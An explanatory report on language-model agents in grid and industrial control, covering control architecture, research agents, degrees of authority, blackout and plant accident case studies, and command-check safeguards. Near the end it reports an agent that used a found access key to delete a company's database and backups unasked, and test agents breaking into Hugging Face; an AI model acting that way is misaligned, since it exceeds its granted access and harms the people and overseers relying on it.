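# Language-model response agents in power grids and industrial control systems: how their errors cause physical harm, and the safeguards

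## Control systems, language-model agents and what they are asked to do

Power grids, water works and factories depend on industrial control systems, which are the controllers, networks and operator screens that measure and adjust a physical process. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the office computers that handle email, billing and planning. In the past three years, researchers and some grid organisations have begun to connect it to language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A response agent uses such a model to read alarms and data, decide what to do about a fault or incident, and propose or issue commands through software tools. A command is any instruction that changes equipment, settings or network connections, such as one to open a circuit breaker or disconnect a controller from the network.

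Whether a language-model agent's mistake only appears on a screen or affects a pump depends mainly on where the agent connects to the control system and who, if anyone, must approve its commands. Understanding both factors requires some knowledge of how a plant is controlled.

### From the sensor to the business network

An electric pump keeps a water tower full. A sensor measures the water level, and the pump's motor, called the actuator, changes it. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the sensor many times a second and runs a fixed program that starts the pump when the level falls below three metres and stops it at five. This control loop runs without an operator and continues if the network above it fails.

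Operators watch many such loops through a supervisory system. For equipment spread over a wide area, this is commonly SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from distant controllers, raises alarms and sends the operator's commands to the controllers. A refinery or power station more often has a distributed control system, which does similar work on one site. An operator in the control room can start the pump manually or change the level at which it stops. Copies of the readings go to a historian, a database of past measurements, and from there to the business network, where other staff use them to plan repairs and budgets.

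The Purdue model sorts these systems into levels. The table follows the version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in seven countries. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Equipment | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | A gauge measures the tank level; a breaker opens |
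| 1 | Local controllers: PLCs and, in substations, remote terminal units | A PLC starts the pump at three metres |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | An operator sees an alarm and changes a setting |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production-management systems, historians | Engineers compare a year of pump readings and schedule a repair |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Staff plan, bill customers and analyse exported data |

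The agencies say that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A response agent does not fit that placement well, because it needs live data from level 2 or 3 to interpret an alarm and a connection back down to those levels to act on it. The plant's owner can provide the data without allowing the connection.

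Some equipment acts without waiting for any supervisory system. A protective relay disconnects equipment within a fraction of a second when current, voltage or frequency leaves set limits. If a tree falls on a line, the relay detects the surge of current and opens the breaker before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. Chemical plants and other hazardous processes have safety instrumented systems, which use separate sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Neither kind of device repairs anything, so after a breaker opens, someone still has to find the fault, reroute supply and reconnect customers. Developers of response agents want their agents to do this slower work.

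### How a model's text becomes a command

A language model produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and for each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that texts from a very large collection become probable under this formula. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes two consequences for engineering. The quality of the output depends heavily on the information the model is given, and the formula does not enforce the laws of electricity. A model can therefore write an impossible voltage as fluently as a correct one, and the reader cannot tell them apart by looking.

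A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as *set_switch(S14, closed)*, ordinary software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model itself only writes text. The same request changes a number in memory if the function belongs to a simulator, but moves a switch in a substation if a developer has connected the function to SCADA.

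Many recent systems make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools and data. The protocol makes new tools easy to add, so owners have reason to be careful, because an agent that could only read data last month may since have gained a tool that can write data.

Rojas and colleagues propose a division of labour that most of the grid research now follows in some form. The language model interprets the request, chooses tools and explains results, while a trusted solver does the arithmetic. A verification step compares the result with physical and operating limits before any number reaches the operator. Similarly, a command check, run by software outside the agent, allows or blocks each proposed command.

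### One alarm, step by step

Suppose the voltage at the far end of a distribution feeder drops to 0.93 per unit (pu) on a winter evening. That is 7% below nominal and under the operator's lower limit of 0.95 pu. SCADA raises an alarm, and the agent's software sends the model its standing instructions and the alarm text.

The agent first calls a tool that returns the state estimate, which is the best estimate of present conditions computed from measurements, forecasts and equipment records. It finds high demand on the feeder and spare capacity on a neighbouring one. A possible remedy is to operate two switches to move the last few streets to the neighbouring feeder. The agent calls a power-flow solver, which calculates the voltages and currents that would result, using a network model (a computed copy of the grid) with the switches in their new positions. The solver returns a voltage of 0.97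 pu and no overloaded lines.

Depending on its authority, the agent may describe the remedy to an operator, or it may send the two switching commands itself, subject to any command check and approval the owner requires. After the switches have moved, the agent reads the voltage again. If the voltage is back within limits, the agent writes a log entry and stops. Otherwise, it repeats the process with the new measurements, and after a set number of attempts it should stop and call a person.

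A control room will need to take over from the agent fairly often. GridDebugAgent, a demonstration agent by Rojas and colleagues that works through a loop of this kind on simulated equipment failures, repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%. That is useful help, but it left 22 cases not fully repaired, and a control room would have had to take those over partway through.

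### Operational faults and cyber incidents

Operational problems include the feeder alarm, an overloaded line, a boiler whose pressure keeps rising and a reactor that has drifted from its recipe. Fixing them means changing the process itself, by switching, adjusting generators or a set temperature, charging or discharging batteries, or disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest.

In a cyber incident, the responder uses different commands, which isolate a suspect computer, block traffic between two parts of the network, or revoke an account's access. These commands go to firewalls, network switches and login systems, and none of them operates a valve directly. Isolating a healthy office computer by mistake interrupts an employee's work for an afternoon, but the same mistake in a plant may cut off the computer that shows operators the pressure in a tank. The PLC would then keep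 running its program, but nobody could see what it was doing or send it new commands.

The two kinds of response also differ in how predictable their effects are. A power-flow solver can estimate how opening a line will change the voltages around it. No comparable equations predict how blocking a network port will affect a water works, so the agent needs an accurate record of which controller depends on which connection, and many old plants do not have one. An agent's location is also a poor guide to which systems it can affect. CISA and its partner agencies list autonomous defence of both office and plant systems among the functions of the business network, so a cyber agent may run at level 4 while its commands take effect at level 2.

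One event can require both responses. An attacker who opens breakers using a stolen account leaves overloaded lines, which are an operational problem, and a compromised account, which is a security problem. An agent that relieves the overload has not secured the account.

### Three research systems

Most published grid agents deal with operational problems, and most of them analyse without acting. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that answers plain-language requests with two standard calculations. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the network within its limits. Contingency analysis removes one line or other element at a time and computes whether the rest of the network would stay within those limits.

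A user might ask GridMind to raise the load at bus 10 (a node of the network) to 50 megawatts. The agent retrieves the current version of the computed network, fills in a structured tool call and reruns the solver. Software then checks that the calculation converged and that power in and power out agree to within 0.0001 per unit. After these checks, the model summarizes the result in a report for an engineer. Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six language models on standard networks of 14 to 300 buses, and all six solved the optimal-power-flow task on the 118-bus network every time. The solver did the mathematics, so the models only had to call it correctly.

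*X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025), from Texas A&M University, extends the same idea to longer jobs. The system divides a request into tasks and sends each to one of eight tool servers, which cover power flow, optimal power flow, contingencies, short circuits, network connections, retrieval of documents and data, plotting, and editing. When asked to find the three most heavily loaded lines on a network and test what happens if each one fails, it plans three tasks in order and passes the results of each to the next. After each tool call, the language model judges whether its own task is complete, so there is no independent check at this step.

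The editing server can remove lines and change voltage limits, but only in the computed case, so its edits don't directly affect equipment. They can still matter. If an agent relaxes a voltage limit in a case that somebody later uses to test commands, the test will pass voltages that it should have rejected.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) goes further and acts. It is designed to find and remove three kinds of violation: a voltage outside its permitted range, a line carrying more than its rating, and a bus cut off from the network. One agent reads the network and its violations, a planner built on a language model writes a list of actions, and an executor carries them out on a copy of the network isolated from any real equipment. A validator then recalculates the network. If the plan has failed or made matters worse, the software restores the earlier state and the planner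 tries again. The planner is instructed to prefer switching, then batteries, and to disconnect load last.

Four of the six language models that Zhang and colleagues tested resolved every scenario, including one with 29 simultaneous violations. The two smallest resolved 63% and 44% of the scenarios. The fastest model took just under six seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than sixteen. Those times are quick for an operator but far too slow for a model to replace a relay.

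These results are weak evidence of how Grid-Agent would perform in a real control room. The test networks had between three and nine controllable elements, so the planner had few options. One of its remedies was to add a battery at a bus of its choice, which no operator can do during an alarm. Zhang and colleagues left a comparison with conventional optimisation software for later work, and they present Grid-Agent as an exploration, not a product ready for use. All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, but newer models alone would not give the planner more elements to control or make the battery remedy practical.

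### Five degrees of authority

"Acting" covers a good deal, and vendors use words such as "autonomous" loosely. It is more useful to ask what the agent may do before a person has to step in. Five degrees cover most designs:

1. Read: the agent collects alarms, measurements and documents, summarises them and answers questions.
2. Advise: it recommends a course of action in words, and an operator decides and works out the command.
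3. Prepare a command: it fills in the exact command, including the device and its new setting, and an operator sends it from the usual screen.
4. Act after approval: it sends the command itself once an operator has agreed.
5. Act alone: it sends the command without asking, and people learn of it afterwards.

The biggest technical change comes when an agent moves from preparing commands to carrying them out after approval. Until then, it can work from a one-way data feed. To carry out commands, its software needs a login and a working route to the equipment, and a fault in the approval screen could let through a command that nobody approved. Lower degrees of autonomy also carry risks, since an operator may act on a summary that omits an important alarm. An owner can give the same agent different degrees of autonomy for different jobs, such as letting it query the historian freely but requiring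 approval for every switching operation.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of agents in factories, sorts them into five levels of capability, from assistance with single tools to systems that improve themselves. An agent's capability does not determine its authority. A very capable agent may have read-only permission, and someone may carelessly give a weak one permission to act.

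### What is in use in late 2026

The best-documented case is outage management at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the high-voltage grid in most of California and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Here "outage" means a generator or line being out of service, usually for planned maintenance, not a blackout. Staff must check every outage request, because an error in one can cause errors in the studies later used to keep the grid within its limits.

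*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account, describes a pilot of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI. In it, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that Genie would look for anomalies in new requests, extract the affected paths and recommend next steps, while operators would keep the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI first met with more than 200 CAISO staff to find out where the work was slow, then trained the tool's models on past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's internal vocabulary.

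OATI now describes the system as live in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports a talk that Gopinathan gave at a 2026 engineering meeting in Montreal. CAISO's western reliability service receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours of work. Each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies for the reviewers. Another agent answers questions about procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts.

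Khuhro also mentions "autonomous agents" that events can trigger. These agents analyse, monitor and advise, and reviewers keep final authority, so the deployment belongs at the first two degrees. The claim of production use rests on the report by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the product. The report gives processing times but no figures for false flags or missed problems, which would be more useful to a buyer.

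Other tools for operators are at the demonstration stage. EPRI (2026), a research institute whose members include utilities, has a free test version of aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. This year's version also suggests basic actions. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations, meaning invented answers, which is a strong claim for a developer to make about its own product. A second EPRI tool, Raphson, runs grid studies after an engineer has approved the scope of work. The tasks EPRI lists for a protection agent in Raphson include checking how relays work together and updating their settings. This is office work on study data, but settings from such studies can end up in relays.

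*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from NLR, a US national laboratory, describes eGridGPT, a research assistant whose role would also be to advise control-room staff, who may face 1,000 alarms an hour. It combines a language model with simulations to make its recommendations.

Many such systems have been announced, but an announcement is not evidence that a system is in use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to develop and evaluate tools in the laboratory's own operations centre for dealing with storms, cyberattacks and other disturbances, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In July the US Department of Energy announced an award to EPRI for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems, one of 278 projects, as reported in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Such an award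 funds research into whether the system can be built.

Utilities also use AI for jobs that involve no response. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes how the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy apply it to parts of the process for connecting new power plants. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using it to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit were holding back wider use, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. That would be hard to excuse if the system had authority to switch equipment. Ren and colleagues judge AI use in factories to be at an early stage, often tied to predefined workflows, and weakest in process control.

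None of these organisations reports giving a language-model agent a live connection that lets it operate grid equipment. An agent somewhere may already have one, because these accounts come mainly from American grid bodies and leave out most equipment makers' products and cyber-defence tools.

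## How a wrong command causes an outage, damage or injury

Equipment responds to a command the same way whoever sends it. If a response agent opens the wrong breaker, the neighbouring lines take on as much extra current as they would if an engineer had opened it by mistake. Accidents that people and ordinary software have caused are therefore a good guide to the harm an agent connected to live equipment could do.

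### Opening a line that others depend on

When several lines join the same two points, nobody chooses which of them the power takes. It divides according to each line's susceptance, a measure of how readily the line carries power. In the simplified calculation that engineers use for quick studies, which ignores losses, the flow on line i is

Fᵢ = P × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

where P is the total power and b is susceptance. Suppose three parallel lines have susceptances in the ratio 2:1:1 and ratings of 120, 80 and 80 MW, a rating being the most power a line can carry continuously without overheating. If the town at the far end needs 200 MW, the first line carries 100 MW and the others carry 50 MW each. All three are within their ratings.

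An agent opens the first line, perhaps because it has misread an alarm as a sign of a fault there. The town still needs 200 MW, so each remaining line carries 100 MW, which is 125% of its rating. The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so each line produces about 56% more heat than it would at its rating, and the wires expand and sag towards the ground. Protection may then trip (automatically disconnect) both lines. If one trips first, the other has to carry all 200 MW, or 250% of its rating, and will very likely trip too. Once both lines have tripped, the town has no power.

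| Power carried | Flows with all three lines | Flows after the first line opens | Loading of each remaining line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 60, 30 and 30 MW | 60 and 60 MW | 75% |
| 160 MW | 80, 40 and 40 MW | 80 and 80 MW | 100% |
| 200 MW | 100, 50 and 50 MW | 100 and 100 MW | 125% |

The command "Open line 1" is safe at 120 MW and reaches its limit at 160 MW, but its wording is the same in every row of the table, so nobody can tell from the text which case holds. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives a short proof that no check that reads only the text can reliably distinguish such cases. Suppose a command is safe in one condition of the equipment and unsafe in another. A check that sees only the command receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of the two cases. If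 it answers at random, it gets only one of the two right on average. A more capable model does no better, because its input still lacks the condition of the equipment.

Besides giving a wrong command, an agent can cause harm by giving the right commands in the wrong order or by failing to act. To take the first line out of service for repairs when the lines are carrying 200 MW, an operator can start generators in the town, which lowers the power on the lines to 160 MW, and then open the line. Opening the line first overloads both remaining lines until the generators are running. If a storm trips the first line, an agent that does nothing leaves the remaining lines overloaded.

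Grid operators try to prepare for such events by following the N-1 criterion, which requires the rest of the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The three-line network at 200 MW already violates this criterion before the agent sends any command.

### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

The power system of the US Southwest was in the same position on the afternoon of 8 September 2011, according to the 2012 inquiry report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. An 11-minute disturbance, in which AI played no part, left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. A customer is usually one meter, so more people than that lost power.

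Arizona Public Service, a utility, sent a technician to isolate a capacitor bank on a 500-kilovolt line. He had done this kind of switching about a dozen times. An operator read him steps 6 to 16 of a written order over the telephone or radio, and he repeated each one back. After completing step 6, while busy arranging help for a later step, he wrote the time on the line for step 8. When he returned to the order, he continued from step 9, skipping steps 7 and 8.

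Step 8 would have closed a switch to route the current around the capacitors. Step 9 was to open a second switch by hand, which is safe when almost no current is flowing through it. Because step 8 was missing, the current arced across the gap as the second switch opened. The technician could not close it again, so he stayed beneath the arcing line and kept cranking to break the arc. The arc lengthened until it connected two of the line's three conductors, and protection disconnected the line in 43 milliseconds.

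FERC and NERC describe the loss of the line as the start of the blackout but not its only cause. The line had tripped two months earlier without wider trouble, but this time it was carrying 1,391 MW on a hot day, with several generators out for maintenance. Its power immediately shifted to other routes. The load on two transformers belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a small utility between the main routes, rose to 130% of their normal rating. The district had set the transformers' relays to trip at about 127%, so both disconnected within 40 seconds.

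A third transformer took over some of their load and lasted about four minutes more, but only because its relay was mistakenly set to trip at 207% of rating instead of the 120% the district intended. The district's plan for losing the first two transformers was to start gas turbines, but the quickest needed about ten minutes.

Voltage was falling too. Heavy flow over long, weak lines lowers the voltage at the far end, which can stall motors such as those in irrigation pumps. A stalled motor draws much more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no useful work, and this lowers the voltage further. At the Blythe substation the voltage dropped to 0.882 pu. After the third transformer tripped, voltage in the district's northern network collapsed, and automatic protection cut off 444 MW of demand in about a minute and a half. The loss of demand then pushed the voltage too high,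 and capacitors that had been supporting it tripped. A command to switch in a capacitor would have been right a minute earlier, but now it would have raised the voltage further.

By the tenth minute, all of San Diego's outside power was coming over five lines from the north. An automatic scheme would cut those lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, and the loss of one more line elsewhere pushed the current to 8,400. Three seconds later, a second automatic scheme, meant to protect a single transformer, tripped generators in Mexico. San Diego and its neighbours then had to import more power, which raised the current to about 9,500 amps. In FERC and NERC's simulation, the current settled near 7,730 amps when the second scheme opened its line without tripping the generators, so San Diego would probably have kept its supply.

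Instead the five lines opened. San Diego, Baja California and the area around Yuma became an island, a part of the grid that has to balance its own generation and demand. Generation was far below demand, so the frequency fell from 60 hertz. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to restore the balance, including 512 MW of demand in Baja California, but about 590 MW of generation tripped there within about a second. The frequency paused at about 57.2 hertz, and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. The whole island had lost power 17 seconds after the separation.

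All three kinds of error appear in this sequence. The technician carried out a correct step too early. The scheme that tripped the Mexican generators worked as designed, but tripping them was the wrong action for the wider grid. Control-room operators failed to act. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of demand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. CAISO thought it had 30 minutes to bring the flow down. The normal limit on those lines did allow 30 minutes, but the separation scheme allowed far less, and no organisation was watching the 8,000-amp threshold.

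Cutting 240 MW may not have been enough. FERC and NERC equate 8,000 amps with 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is roughly 620 amps. The current was near 8,700 amps just before the separation, so by this rough estimate the cut alone would have left it slightly above 8,000.

Operators also had poor information. Three seconds after the first line tripped, the readings on the two overloaded transformers' meters exceeded the top of the scale and were no longer accurate. Arizona Public Service told its neighbours that the line would be back within minutes, so the regional coordinator waited. But nobody could reconnect the line because the voltages at its two ends had drifted too far out of step, and reconnecting a line in that condition can damage generators. A response agent given the same message would have had the same reason to wait.

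It took 12 hours to restore power to all customers in San Diego. Water and sewage pumping stations lost power, sewage spills closed beaches, and traffic was jammed for hours. The temperature in El Centro had reached 115°F (46°C) that day, and an outage in such heat endangers people who are old or ill.

### Heat, pressure and moving machinery

In a plant, harm often begins when more heat or material enters a vessel than leaves it. For heat, the balance is

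m × c × (dT/dt) = Q_in − Q_out

where m is the mass in the vessel, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, dT/dt is the rate at which the temperature rises, and the two Q terms are heat entering (or produced inside) and heat leaving. Imagine a reactor that holds five tonnes of a watery mixture. The reaction produces 500 kilowatts of heat and the cooling system removes the same amount, so the temperature is steady. If an agent closes the cooling valve, the temperature rises by about 1.4°C a minute, or 14°C in ten minutes.

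The real rise would probably be faster, because most reactions speed up as they warm and so produce more heat. Eventually the liquid boils or gives off gas, and the pressure in the closed vessel climbs until a relief valve opens or something breaks. Reopening the cooling valve after two minutes would very likely have stopped this. After twenty minutes, the reaction may be producing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and reopening the valve would then be too late. A safety instrumented system should act before then, if it is working and nobody has bypassed it.

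Pressure can build without a chemical reaction, for instance when a pump keeps running against a closed valve. A tank overflows if its inlet stays open too long, and a mixer can be damaged if it runs in a nearly empty tank.

Taukoor and colleagues give examples of commands that are acceptable in one state of a machine and forbidden in another. For a small mixing tank, their rules allow "Switch the heater on" at 40°C but forbid it at 92°C, and allow "Open inlet valve for filling" when the tank is 50% full but forbid it at 96%. On another machine, the command to set the speed to 100 revolutions per minute is acceptable only while a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, is clear. A broken beam may mean that someone's arm is inside. Taukoor and colleagues ran none of these commands on equipment and wrote most of the rules themselves, so the examples don't show how often such errors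 happen.

Disabling a machine's light curtain is the most direct way for a command to injure someone, and the grid has a similar hazard. Line crews work on conductors that an operator has disconnected, and a command to close the wrong breaker could make those conductors live. The crews hang "do not operate" tags on switches and connect the conductors to earth, which limits the voltage where they are working and lets protection trip the line. An agent that reads only electrical measurements would have no record of the paper tags, and might try to restore supply through the disconnected line because it has no voltage and spare capacity.

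### How containing a cyber incident can stop a process

When an intruder may have entered an office computer, security staff typically isolate it from the network, kill the suspect program, reimage the machine (erase it and install a clean copy of its software) or shut it down. Parsons, in *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, written for the security training organisation SANS, warns that the same responses in a plant can halt production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The article is a practitioner's advice and gives no figures on how often this happens.

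Isolation can cause a loss of view, in which operators can no longer see what the process is doing, or a loss of control, in which they can see it but cannot change it. The water-tower pump described earlier starts when the level falls below three metres. In many water systems, the level sensor is at the tower and the PLC is beside the pump, several kilometres away. An agent that blocks suspicious traffic between the two sites sends no command to the pump, but it stops new readings from reaching the PLC. If the PLC's program keeps using the last reading, say 2.9 metres, the pump will run until the tower overflows. If the program stops the pump when data is missing, the tower slowly empties and customers lose pressure.

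Killing a program has similar effects if the program was passing alarms to the operators' screens. Reimaging is slow and sometimes impossible, since many industrial devices don't run an ordinary operating system and, as Parsons points out, staff can't rebuild them quickly with the methods used for office computers. A clean copy of the software may also lack settings that engineers made for that plant over many years.

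In 2006, heavy data traffic on the internal control network of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant locked up the controllers of two water pumps, after which the reactor unit shut down (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*). The accident did not begin with a security response or involve AI, but a security tool that sends large numbers of queries across a control network might have the same effect.

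The other accident was in 1999 near Bellingham, Washington. A computer failure locked the control room out of a fuel pipeline, and technicians could not relieve the pressure. The pipeline ruptured, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight others. Krebs covers the investigation in one sentence, which doesn't show how much the computer failure contributed compared with other causes.

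An agent that never isolates anything is no safer, because an intruder may be about to open breakers or change a recipe. Parsons suggests that staff can keep a process running under control while they contain the threat if they understand the threat, have restricted it, and see no effect on the physical process. Judging the last condition takes engineers and operators as well as security staff. An agent that reads only security logs cannot judge it, and the effect can change within the hour. Disconnecting an operator screen during a planned stop may do no harm, but during a furnace start-up it could leave the crew unable to see the temperature when they most need it.

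### Why "off" is not always safe

If an agent switches everything off as a last resort when in doubt, there can still be a lot of work to do afterwards. This was the case when Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power on 7 March 2008, as described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008).

The reactor had lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what it boils into steam. It shut down when the water level fell to 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark, but the level kept falling. At 35 inches below zero, two backup systems began to inject water, and the level reached about 60 inches below zero before it recovered. The fuel stayed covered because its top is at about 150 inches below zero. The flow from one backup system was swinging up and down, so operators had to control it by hand. Nuclear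 fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, and the plant removed this decay heat by sending steam to the condenser. If an agent had "made safe" the valves, pumps or controls that supplied water and removed heat, it would have made a successful shutdown dangerous.

A routine software update appears to have caused the 48-hour plant shutdown, and no AI was involved. According to Krebs, an engineer installed the update on a computer in the plant's business network that monitored chemical data from a control system. The engineer did not know that the update was designed to keep the data on the two systems the same. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the plant shut down. Company technicians had already discovered that the business and control networks could communicate in both directions, but they had not yet fixed the problem.

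The two accounts differ on whether the water level actually fell. Krebs writes that safety systems treated missing data as a drop in the level, while the regulator's notice records a real drop and lists the cause of the feedwater loss as still under investigation. The reset may have interrupted the feedwater controls and caused a real drop, but neither document confirms this. Both report that the shutdown worked. Restarting an office computer was enough to trigger it, which is more troubling because this would be one of a cyber agent's most ordinary tasks.

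The safe position also differs from one device to the next. When power fails, a furnace's fuel valve should normally close, but a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor should usually open. Opening a breaker makes a line safer for the crew repairing it, but may cut off a hospital or stop the fans that clear smoke from a tunnel. Engineers have to decide the safe state for each piece of equipment, sometimes separately for starting, running and stopping, before anyone can tell an agent to put the equipment in that state.

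### Harm by language-model agents so far

One query of news reports and one of research papers, both run on 4 December 2026, found no confirmed case in which a language-model agent had caused physical harm in a power grid, water works or factory. The search did not include databases of industrial incidents, and companies may keep such events private. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant whom Krebs interviewed about Hatch, said that the nuclear regulator documents all unusual events, whereas other industrial sites don't make theirs public.

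The nearest case was in business software. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car-rental firms. According to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the agent was doing a routine job when a login did not match. It found an access key elsewhere in the system and used it to send a deletion command that no one had requested. The key's permissions were unrestricted, and the command ran without confirmation. The account comes mainly from the company's founder, who had reason to blame his suppliers. PocketOS later recovered part of the data, but restoring a backup cannot undo physical damage such as a burst vessel.

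In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This year's best-known loss of control over agents, it also stayed within computer networks. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says such events have so far occurred "in cyberspace". His conference remark is one expert's view and can't replace a survey of plants.

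The lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety because, as far as published accounts show, very few agents have operated equipment. Taukoor and colleagues mention one experimental system, built by Hofmann and others, in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller. Simulations cannot yet substitute for experience with real equipment. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) reports that a language model made correct decisions during upsets across a whole plant process, but also that no published study has measured how far such results carry over from simulation to a real plant.

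## How language-model agents differ from rule-based automation

Owners of grids and plants already let automatic equipment open breakers, stop machines and disconnect customers without human approval. They can do this because engineers wrote the equipment's rules in advance and can work out how it will respond to a given measurement. Nobody writes out a language-model agent's decisions beforehand, so the usual ways of approving automatic equipment only partly work for these agents.

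### Four rule-based systems and an agent

Protective relays have the simplest rules. A common type of overcurrent relay trips after a delay t that depends on the current:

t = M × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the current at which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier that an engineer sets. With M at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1.0 second at twice Iₛ and about 0.43 seconds at five times Iₛ. An engineer can use this formula to calculate the intended delay for any current, including currents that nobody has tested.

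Controller logic, the program in a PLC, is longer but works through a fixed list of inputs in a fixed order. An automatic grid protection scheme covers a wider area. It might disconnect three specified generators if two specified lines trip while they are carrying more than 2,000 MW. Engineers choose the trigger and the response from simulations, often months before the scheme first acts. A scripted security playbook applies the same kind of preset rules to cyber incidents. It might disconnect an office computer that triggers an alert, but call the duty engineer if the alert is about a control-room computer.

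The table compares typical designs.

| | Protective relay | Controller logic | Automatic grid scheme | Security playbook | Response agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current, voltage, frequency | Fixed list of sensor signals and settings | Line status and flows at named places | Alerts in a known format | Measurements, alarms, documents and any other text its tools return |
| Possible commands | Open or reclose certain breakers | Change the outputs wired to it | A short list of switching actions | The steps in the script | Any sequence of calls to its tools |
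| Repeatability | Same measurements, same decision | Same inputs and stored values, same outputs | Same trigger, same action | Same alert, same branch | May differ between identical cases |
| Response time | Milliseconds to seconds | Usually under a second | Under a second to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Change control | An engineer calculates and loads new settings | An engineer edits the program | Affected grid organisations review a new study | Staff edit and approve the script | Behaviour can change with the model, prompt, tools, documents or memory |
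| Testing before use | Inject test currents and time the trip | Run the program on simulated inputs | Simulate the listed events and test the signals | Send a sample alert down every branch | Run a sample of scenarios |

The range of commands is the easiest of these properties to narrow. If an agent's only tool opens or closes twelve switches, it has 24 possible commands, and an engineer can review each one. But the agent can still combine them into nearly eight million five-command sequences, and whether each step is safe depends on the grid's condition at that moment.

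Agents respond too slowly for some work. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, excludes them from protection and from the fastest frequency control, which act within milliseconds to seconds. The paper identifies a use for agents in decisions that take minutes to days, which people now make.

Some products mix the two kinds of system. If a playbook uses a language model at one step to judge whether an alert is serious, that step has the properties in the last column even though the playbook's other steps are fixed.

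### How text generation affects commands

A language model's probabilities for the next token come from a score z for each candidate:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software usually draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores and a software setting called temperature (T). Suppose that only two switches, S14 and S41, are plausible and that S14's score is higher by 2. At T = 1, the output names S14 about 88% of the time and S41 about 12%. At T = 0.5, it still names S41 about 2% of the time. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the higher score.

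Setting the temperature to zero makes an agent more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Model services often process many customers' requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change the ranking of two possible next words with nearly equal scores. Listing the same alarms in a different order can change the scores by much more. If a fully repeatable agent wrongly chooses switch S14, it will make the same mistake every time it receives the same input.

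Invented content has a different cause. A language model generates probable text, and a probable switch number may not be real. If the records don't include the switch the agent needs, the model may fill the gap with "S15" because it fits the sequence of names around it. Ordinary software can reject S15 if no such switch exists, but this check won't catch the error if S15 is a real switch two streets away.

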